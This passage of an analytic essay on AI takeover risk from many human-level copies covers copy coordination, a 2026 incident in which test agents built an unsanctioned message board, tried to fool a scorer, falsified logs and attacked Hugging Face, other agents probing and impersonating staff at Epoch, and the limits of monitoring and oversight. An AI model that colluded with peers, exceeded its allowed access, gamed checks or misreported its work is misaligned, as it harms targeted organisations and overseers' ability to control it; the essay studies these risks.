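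The prediction becomes less reliable when the copies' contexts differ. A copy that has spent a week on tax returns may choose differently from one that has spent the week designing chips, and even copies reading the same text can choose differently by chance. If r drops to 70% in the example above, helping is no longer worthwhile. Plans that need many copies are even more fragile. If a plan needs all of 1,000 copies to act, and each independently does so with a probability of 99.9%, all of them act only 37% of the time.

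Doubt about whether a situation is real would also make it harder for the copies to act together. If 99 of every 100 apparent chances to escape control are tests, and a copy can't tell which one is real, a copy that takes every chance has a 99% probability of being caught on its first attempt. The developer also learns how its duplicates would behave, since they would probably have done the same. To avoid this, the copies would need a signal that all of them could see and people couldn't easily fake. A major world event might work, but a copy that knows only the text in front of it can't be certain that the event happened.

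Copies that reason identically also tend to act identically, but an attack on human institutions would need them to do different jobs. To divide up roles without talking, copies in the same situation would need something to tell them apart, such as a task number. Coordination through identical reasoning is therefore better suited to simple joint choices, such as staying silent about another copy's misbehaviour, than to running a campaign.

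Experiments suggest that copies of a language model can sometimes coordinate without communicating, but not reliably. In *Subversion via Focal Points* (2025), Olli Järviniemi gave two isolated copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet the shared goal of getting a sabotaged program past a monitor. One copy wrote the programmer's instructions and the other wrote the monitor's, so each had to guess what secret signal the other would choose. They usually failed because they chose different signals, but they sometimes chose the same signal even though it wasn't obvious. Long and Teplica's *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) had models play a repeated game in which players could contribute to a common pot. Telling a model that it was playing against itself, instead of another AI agent, significantly changed how much it cooperated, but didn't always make it more cooperative.

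### What happened in the Hugging Face incident

The best evidence about coordination in a large group comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, with some of their safeguards switched off. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly.

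OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

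The board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked the others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. However, the agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them spent days looking for a general way to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

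The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task, then sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all those sent on the board while it was active. Agents appointed owners for shared work and developed conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures.

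Many agents also took risks for the group. Some experiments could reveal how the scorer worked but were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Agents seeking volunteers looked for others that had nearly used up their budgets, and sometimes pressured them heavily. One agent that still had a very large budget objected that ending its run would forfeit its chance. After others urged it on, it reasoned that its prospects were already close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding on other agents' work and only a few explicit trades, so most of the help came without an agreed return.

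The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer in its systems. On the morning of 11 July, one agent showed that it could read some of the company's data. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 of the agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

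| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

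Roughly 500 of the agents that used the board never joined the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack took part, so most of the 500 were probably not running at the time. The investigators found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out entirely. Another kept using access it should not have had but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it".

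The group was willing to break into a company's servers, but when one agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. The first agent complied.

No agent alerted a person. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were a proper authority.

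The coordination often broke down. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work even though it had asked them to wait. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all those the analysis identified as leading coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process probably shut them down. Activity had already dropped a long way by 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

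### How far it bears on coordination against people

The incident shows that agents can begin communicating even when their developer intended them to work alone, and that hundreds of them can organise themselves within days. Many agents also helped others to the detriment of their own tasks, which partly supplies the evidence missing from the earlier tests of misalignment. Sharing the same weights may have made this easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, and suggest that the agents shared implicit context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

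However, the agents didn't start with a common plan. Each was trying to complete its own task, and they cooperated because they faced the same obstacle. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Part of that training happened while agents were already using an earlier improvised message board, which first appeared in May. The habit of helping peers may therefore have come directly from training, without any reasoning about duplicates or loyalty to other AIs as such. A learned habit could still be dangerous, but a developer would have a better chance of removing it than of removing a hidden plan.

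*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. That is fair, but such misalignment isn't the same as hostility to people. The agents put great effort into deceiving an automated scorer and getting round automated security checks, yet investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from humans. They left tens of thousands of messages on their developer's own systems. A secret rebellion would have needed far more discipline, and the agents would have risked the failure of the whole rebellion rather than a failed test.

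The participants' silence is more worrying, because a single informant can end a conspiracy that would survive the loss of some members. If 1,300 agents decide independently whether to raise the alarm and none does, the chance that a given agent would is below about 0.23%, at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, a million copies would still include about 2,300 informants. But the agents influenced one another and had much the same training, so the true number of informants could be close to zero. It could also be much higher if the agents had an obvious way to report problems and had learned to use it.

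The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out deliberate deception. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. One of the three investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". That seems right as a description of how readily agents will cooperate on forbidden work, but the incident is much weaker evidence that they would risk everything on a joint attack against the people in charge of them.

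### Whether rival AI systems would check one another

The balance-of-power objection is that rival developers' systems would keep one another in check. If one developer's copies tried to seize control, other developers' systems could help people stop them. Those systems might notice the attempt sooner than people would, and they would be just as fast as the copies making it.

Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems wouldn't help if they were willing to coordinate against us, but whether they would be willing is the point in dispute. If even one capable system stays loyal to humans, controls enough resources and can get people to listen, it is a serious obstacle to the others.

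In the earlier example of ten models with independent chances of scheming, some would nearly always be loyal. The balance of power becomes less reliable as the models' faults become more correlated.

Rival governments could end up running AI systems with much the same faults. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's essay, assumes that the first developer of human-level AI would have it to itself for only six months to two years. Others would then deploy their own versions, which might closely resemble the original because copying a working design is cheaper than inventing a new one. The essay predicts fierce competition between an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one, in which the side that is behind has little time for safety work.

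Misaligned systems with different aims might also make a deal. Suppose each of two systems has a 10% chance of seizing control alone, but together they have a 60% chance and would split the gains equally. The alliance gives each an expected share of 30%, three times what it could expect alone. But each has to trust the other not to betray it to humans beforehand or turn on it afterwards. Human conspirators have the same problem, and often fail because of it.

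### Drexler's case that developers can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building AI as a collection of separate services, makes the fullest case that such alliances are avoidable. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he rejects the assumption that several highly capable systems would inevitably act as one. His argument concerns systems well above human level, but it should apply at least as well to less capable ones.

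He points out that collusion depends on conditions that developers can influence. It is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly, remember past interactions and can communicate freely. It gets harder as the number of systems grows and as their training, knowledge and goals become more varied. Developers can also limit what passes between systems, give them short tasks with no lasting memory, and have some systems look for flaws in what others propose. Developers don't need to trust any particular system, as long as the systems are unlikely to all deceive people in the same way.

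If ten reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden danger in a plan, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. A fault shared by the reviewers would remove most of that protection, and the same is true of copies that check one another's work.

Pricing experiments support the point about repeated interaction. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The models kept prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. But agents that have strong reasons to cooperate may still do it poorly. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, more capable agents were not reliably more helpful.

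In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, argued against relying on AI systems to check one another. He argued that sufficiently intelligent agents could reason about each other's code and make commitments that the other side could verify, so they would behave like a single agent however their developers tried to divide them. If he is right, using different AI systems offers little protection against superintelligence. But he explicitly excluded human-level intelligences, because they could not verify such commitments. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect a takeover by roughly human-level systems.

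At human level, the more damaging objection is that developers may not prevent collusion, even though Drexler shows that they can. They have commercial reasons not to create the conditions he recommends. Customers want agents that remember earlier work, run for days and cooperate with other agents. Using one model for everything is also cheaper than maintaining several.

The precautions do not always work. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were mostly copies of one model, ran for days and had a common problem to solve, so nearly everything about them favoured collusion. Isolation was the one precaution that should have stopped them, and it failed. The incident fits Drexler's account of when collusion happens, but it also shows the danger of relying on a single barrier.

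Wijk and colleagues searched for activity on the board and obtained 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. If 700 agents took part, about 35 of them were Sol agents. That is about 30% of the Sol agents on the board, compared with about 60% of the internal model's agents. Sol agents therefore seem to have been less willing or less able to join.

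That gap may have other causes, since the two models were trained differently and their agents may have run at different times or with different budgets. Both models came from the same company, so the comparison is weak evidence of how rival companies' systems would treat one another. But a participation rate of 30% is high for agents whose developer meant them to have no contact with anyone. For a second model to serve as a check, its developer would have to train it to refuse such invitations and report them, because different weights alone would not be enough.

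## Whether people could oversee them

If people can't count on other AI systems to expose a plot, they have to notice it themselves. The argument's fifth premise is that people would fail to notice, because too many copies would be doing too much for anyone to follow.

Oversight capacity depends on how much of the copies' activity people and their tools check, how well they check it, and how soon somebody can step in. Suppose a developer checks a share f of all activity, each check has a probability d of recognising a harmful act, and somebody then has a probability t of intervening before the harm happens. The chance of stopping a given harmful act is

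f × d × t.

A developer that checks everything, recognises half of the harmful acts and responds in time to half of those stops only a quarter of them. Hiring more readers wouldn't help, because the developer already checks everything. Most public data on AI concern what models can do, not how well people watch them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes metrics that would help show whether oversight is keeping up with AI-run research.

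### Reading the work of 30,000 agents

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. We can estimate how much reading that could create by assuming that each agent writes 50 tokens (about 37 words) a second without stopping, and that a person reads 240 words a minute. Neither speed comes from Anthropic.

Together the agents would write about 1.1 million words a second. A person reads four words a second, so keeping up would take about 280,000 people reading without pause. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so covering every hour would take about 1.2 million staff. Reading only a thousandth of the output would take about 1,200 staff.

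Real agents spend some of their time waiting for software. If they wrote only a tenth of the time, reading everything they wrote would take about 120,000 staff. But people read unfamiliar code much more slowly than 240 words a minute, so the actual number would be higher. The argument also concerns populations larger than 30,000 agents. Reading the output of a million copies writing at the assumed speed would take 39 million full-time staff.

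Nobody reads everything that human employees write, let alone everything they think. Managers look at results and assume that most of their staff are honest and that colleagues will speak up if someone isn't. So oversight need not take 1.2 million people. How much people need to read depends on how far they can trust the copies in the same way, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident stayed silent, which is a reason not to assume very much.

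A leading developer could easily afford to have people read a sample. At $200,000 a year each, 1,200 readers would cost $240 million a year, about 0.6% of the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Reading everything would cost about six times that spending. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's capacity to run them, which grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, the share that the same 1,200 people could read would fall from one part in 1,000 to one in 4,600 after a year and one in 21,000 after two.

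### What a sample catches

Suppose reviewers read a randomly chosen share f of the transcripts (the records of agents' runs). If m transcripts contain harmful acts, the chance of reading at least one of those is 1 − (1 − f)^m. The table shows this chance when reviewers read one in 1,000 transcripts.

| Transcripts containing harmful acts | Chance that readers see at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
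| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Random sampling is good at finding recurring faults. If the copies share a fault that shows up in one task in 1,000, and each of the 30,000 agents does a task an hour, people reviewing the samples will probably come across it within a few days. They will almost certainly miss an act that happens only once, as an attempt to seize control might.

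The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how often models compromise real organisations during testing. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), Anthropic found six runs in which a model had done so, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of one run in 1,000 would have had a 0.6% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic would have had to read about 15,000 randomly chosen runs to have an even chance of finding one.

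Anthropic did better than random sampling by looking only where the models could have done this kind of harm. Other developers could likewise read everything agents do that moves money, changes security settings or touches the model's weights, and very little else. If such work made up one part in 1,000 of the total, reading all of it would take the same 1,200 people. This depends on knowing in advance which work is dangerous and on readers understanding what they see, which is hard when one agent's transcript makes sense only alongside several others. For example, it can be hard to tell from a single transcript whether somebody asked an agent to delete a file.

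### What growing output did to code review

In code review at software companies, one programmer reads another's proposed change, called a pull request, before it goes into the product. AI tools have multiplied the number of pull requests at some companies, which makes those companies a fair test of what happens when output grows faster than people's capacity to check it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month, when the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Total volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers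 had grown only 1.5 times.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table combines these shares with the growth in volume.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
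| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, yet the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

The software did not get visibly worse, which it should have done if oversight had simply collapsed. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have taken care. He and colleagues found that, compared with other changes by the same developer in the same month, these changes received about 9% more review comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

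He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they warn that these measures miss some defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes. The measures are further limited as evidence on the argument from numbers, because people undo a change when it breaks something, and a change that works but serves an aim nobody intended would not prompt them to do so.

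Public software projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects run by 224 organisations. People formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with a trace, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it may reflect who the contributors were more than AI use. For contributors who operated fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their work already got less review than other people's in early 2024, before such tools were in use, when the rate was only about 50%.

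*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment. It isn't clear whether each review takes more work when AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis that found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code, whereas He and colleagues found no increase. But human review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, which builds such models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

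### Using AI to watch AI

The company in the code-review study coped mainly by automating review, and a developer with a million copies would have to do the same. A monitor is an AI system that reads other systems' work and flags whatever looks wrong. It can read everything at all hours and pass only a small part on to people. Developers already treat monitoring as a standard precaution. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists it under AI control, which covers safeguards meant to work even if a model is misaligned.

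Suppose again that 30,000 agents each do one task an hour, producing 720,000 transcripts a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that flags 90% of the harmful transcripts and 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce about 729 alerts a day, nine of them real. If the monitor points to the suspicious passage and each alert takes 20 minutes to check, about 30 people can review them all. With random sampling, 1,200 people would have only a 1% chance of seeing any particular one of the ten. But the 30 reviewers would get 80 false alarms for every real one, and people who get that many false alarms tend to start dismissing alerts.

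Thorough monitoring is also expensive. According to an attendee's notes on a talk by two OpenAI researchers, posted on benarent, OpenAI used over 3 million hours of chip time to review over 7 billion agent runs in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. If the notes are right, that is about a second and a half per run. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in API credits (payment for using a model) on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, 7 billion runs would cost about $2 trillion. Falling prices will help, but for now a developer reviewing billions of runs can examine only a few of them closely.

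Monitoring works worst when the monitor is built from the same model as the agents it watches, because their failures are correlated and a second check loses much of its benefit. The monitor may miss some flaws because the model never learned to recognise them. It may also accept an agent's faulty justifications because it would have produced the same ones. Something like this happened when GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the Hugging Face transcripts. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that, according to METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, the agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, which he called "very credulous". If the model is misaligned, the monitor might even recognise a problem and not report it.

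A developer can test a monitor by giving it transcripts that people already know to be harmful and counting how many it flags. This measures its performance only on the kinds of harm that people thought to include. A second monitor can help to estimate how much the first one misses. Suppose the first finds 90 harmful transcripts, the second finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists. The first monitor found 72 of the second's 80, or 90%. If it found the same share of all the harmful transcripts, its 90 finds suggest a total of about 100. This estimate assumes that the monitors miss things independently. If both miss the same kinds of harm, those transcripts appear on neither list, and the true total could be far higher.

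### Whether the models' reasoning stays readable

People and monitors can oversee a model more easily when it writes out its reasoning before it acts. Developers' disclosures in 2026 suggest that this reasoning was still readable enough to explain much of what their agents did. Anthropic could tell from it that in two of its six runs, Claude had concluded that a real company must be part of the exercise. In another run, Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and decided it was not, partly because it took the year on the computer's clock, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. Wijk and colleagues likewise relied on the agents' reasoning to work out why so many joined the attack on Hugging Face.

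These examples also show why readable reasoning isn't enough. Mythos 5's reasoning was clear but wrong, and a monitor that believed it would have had no reason to intervene. A model may also leave out what actually influenced its choice. The most useful evidence is probably the reasoning together with a record of the agent's actions, so that a reader can notice when the two don't match.

Models' reasoning may not stay as readable as it is now. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere jointly warned that the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning was fragile. If developers reward models for reasoning that looks good, models may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what they do. Future models might also do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Developers could avoid the first problem by not training on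 how the reasoning looks, but models that think without words might be faster or cheaper, which would make them hard for developers to turn down.

### How long it takes to notice

Delays in oversight matter more when agents work fast. At the speed assumed above, one agent writes 135,000 words in an hour. AISI quickly contained its July incident once it knew of it, but its security team noticed the unusual data transfers only on 28 July, three days after the tests began, according to Shivam's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. Security specialists quoted in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) were surprised that AI companies lacked the internal controls to see such behaviour in real time.

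Other cases took months to become public. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Agents tried to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June, and Transluce, an outside research group, reported the attempts to the government on 28 September. These delays overstate how long it took someone to notice, because companies investigate before they publish. But the backlog is large. *What Also Happened*, a post on thezvi, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

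Oversight also depends on people acting on the problems they notice. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's security system sent an alert about unusual activity on the company's internal network. According to Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), the engineers on duty saw that the traffic came from the tests and let the tests continue. It was reasonable to attribute the traffic to the tests, but the engineers judged poorly in assuming it was harmless.

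An incident in October shows both quick and slow detection. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) is the target's account of three events that occurred while an outside company, Trajectory Labs, was testing how agents behave when they can't succeed. Trajectory Labs asked the agents to retrieve the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them never to give up. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch has not independently confirmed.

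On 20 October about 40 agents run by Trajectory Labs began probing Epoch's website for administrators' credentials and private test records. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch noticed and set up a hotline through which the agents could write to its staff. The agents sent 487 messages in three hours, some of them pretending to be from real Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs found out by rereading the agents' transcripts, apparently after Epoch had noticed, and told Epoch the next morning.

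Trajectory Labs and Epoch agreed to continue the tests on a copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents got back to the real site despite the new restrictions. Epoch agreed to further tests from 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access, and the agents again probed the site and impersonated people. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, 13 days after the first event. Trajectory Labs admitted that it should have asked Epoch's permission first and that it had too few protections. It now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

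No agent reached any private data, and the agents had been told never to give up, so what they did is a poor guide to how agents usually behave. But their operator had only about 40 agents to oversee and was studying misbehaviour. After the first event, both organisations knew exactly what to worry about, and agents still reached the real website three days later.

### What a developer can do that an employer can't

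Comparing copies with human staff can also make oversight look harder than it is, because a developer can do things with copies of a model that no employer can do with employees. It can record everything the copies do, put one of them through the same temptation a thousand times with no memory of the earlier attempts, or stop all of them in the middle of a task and restart them from the previous day's saved state. After an incident, it can replay the situation many times with one detail changed and see whether the agents still misbehave. If they stop, the developer has probably learned something about the cause.

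Pausing is especially useful against delay, because a developer can make agents wait for approval before they take a risky step. Suppose each of the 30,000 agents takes one action a minute, and one action in 1,000 needs a person's approval. If each of the resulting 30 requests a minute takes ten minutes to check, 300 people must be on duty at any time, or about 1,260 full-time staff. The harm can't happen while the agent waits, so the developer doesn't have to react faster than the agents for those actions, but its staff still have to recognise bad requests.

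Each of these advantages has a weak point. Records help only if somebody reads them and they are accurate. The agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their own work logs, Qubit notes, so a developer needs records that agents can't alter. Repeated tests help less if a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. An agent may also not stop when told to. Anthropic reviewed Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainer in the AISI tests and found the model "very difficult to shift" from its course, even after the company had told the model it was dealing with real people, the Associated Press reports.

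A developer can avoid that last problem by pausing the agent instead of arguing with it, but a pause also stops useful work. With 80 false alarms for every real one, anyone who shuts down 30,000 agents because of one alert will usually have to explain why work was lost to a false alarm.

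## How long AI would stay at roughly human level

A slow takeoff, in which AI stayed at roughly human level for years, would give people more warning and give developers years to improve their oversight. If AI moved far beyond that level within months, developers would have little time to build better monitors or recover from a mistake.

The length of the human-level stage also affects how much the argument from numbers matters. If the stage lasts ten years, a huge population of human-level copies is a danger in itself. If it lasts three months, the copies matter mainly because they build the stronger system that follows, and the older worry about superintelligence becomes more important.

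### How software could improve itself

Chip factories take years to build, so the quickest way past human level is probably to write better software for existing chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson modelled this in their 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. They assume that AI systems can already do every task in AI research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who then improve the software faster. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Eth and Davidson call the result a software intelligence explosion if the first effect is stronger, and a fizzle if the second is.

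They illustrate this with a toy model that measures progress in research papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the second needs six, which takes two researchers three months. The third needs 18, which takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress slows.

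If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the model reaches infinity after 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. Real software would run into physical limits first, but nobody knows how far above human level those limits are.

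Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson describe the balance with a single number, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of software then needs about 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers are available to do it. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The threshold is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 progress accelerates, and below 1 it slows down.

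Software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote. They guessed that a large new workforce of AI researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until software is 32 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 930 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 300 days |
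| 1 | The same | 150 days |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 84 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 73 days |

Software could improve quickly even in a fizzle. At r = 0.7, it still gets about 30 times better within a year, which Eth and Davidson thought might roughly match the yearly gains of leading AI systems from software, hardware and spending combined. The length of the first doubling matters as much as r. If it took six months instead of one, all the times in the last column would be six times as long, and even at r = 2 the improvement would take well over a year.

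A 32-fold improvement in software wouldn't necessarily end the human-level stage. Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled when it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would, so a developer could use the whole gain to run 32 times as many copies at the same human level. Eth and Davidson expect developers to prefer more capable models, as they have so far, but their model of software progress doesn't determine when AI would stop being roughly human-level.

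### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

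Eth and Davidson raised these figures to a best guess of 1 to 4 because the figures mostly measure efficiency and leave out new capabilities, as well as gains that multiply one another, such as better training combined with better tools. They then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and their scenario holds computing power fixed.

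The final range spans the threshold and depends on adjustments that are judgements, each as large as the difference it is meant to settle. Eth and Davidson concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed and people didn't prevent it. The evidence supports taking an explosion seriously, but it is too weak to show which side of the threshold is more likely.

A fixed supply of chips could slow AI researchers because they need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If experiments are essential, a million extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that AI researchers could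 choose experiments better, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute.

The reply is weaker if some discoveries only help at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that algorithmic progress has been much faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme version, better algorithms stop helping once they need more compute than is available, however many researchers work on them. Trammell's proposed limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once would slow progress further.

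Training a leading model may also take months, and even a very large number of researchers cannot use the next model until it has been trained. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute. But such delays matter for the human-level stage, because an extra two months would nearly double the shortest times in the table.

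### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has given good enough evidence for such rapid growth. He criticizes earlier arguments by David Chalmers and Bostrom that self-improving machines would soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims need correspondingly strong evidence, and that showing they are possible isn't enough.

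He points out that fast growth often levels off. A 1960 model that fitted past population growth implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. An estimate of r from today's software may likewise stop applying long before machines are far beyond human level.

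Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, continued only because the industry spent far more on research.

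The semiconductor example supports his case less than it seems to. Capacity doubled every two years for 43 years, which is more than 21 doublings, or about a three-million-fold increase. Research effort grew 18-fold, which is about four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which implies an r of about 5, close to the estimates of 5 to 7 that Eth and Davidson give for computing hardware. This shows that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1. Chip progress did not become explosive, because better chips did not do chip research themselves. Returns to research look far lower for drugs, so how long AI would stay at roughly human level depends partly on which of these fields AI software resembles.

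Thorstad's doubts apply more to the later stages of growth in AI intelligence than to its start. AI would leave the human-level range long before it was a thousand times more intelligent than people, and a short burst of growth might be enough to take it past that range. But if he is right that growth soon levels off, AI could stay at or slightly above human level for a long time, which is when the number of AI systems matters most.

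### Whether feedback is strong enough now

Eth and Davidson's model starts after AI has fully automated research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partial automation that exists today could already keep progress accelerating without growth in compute or human staff. They say it could if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1.

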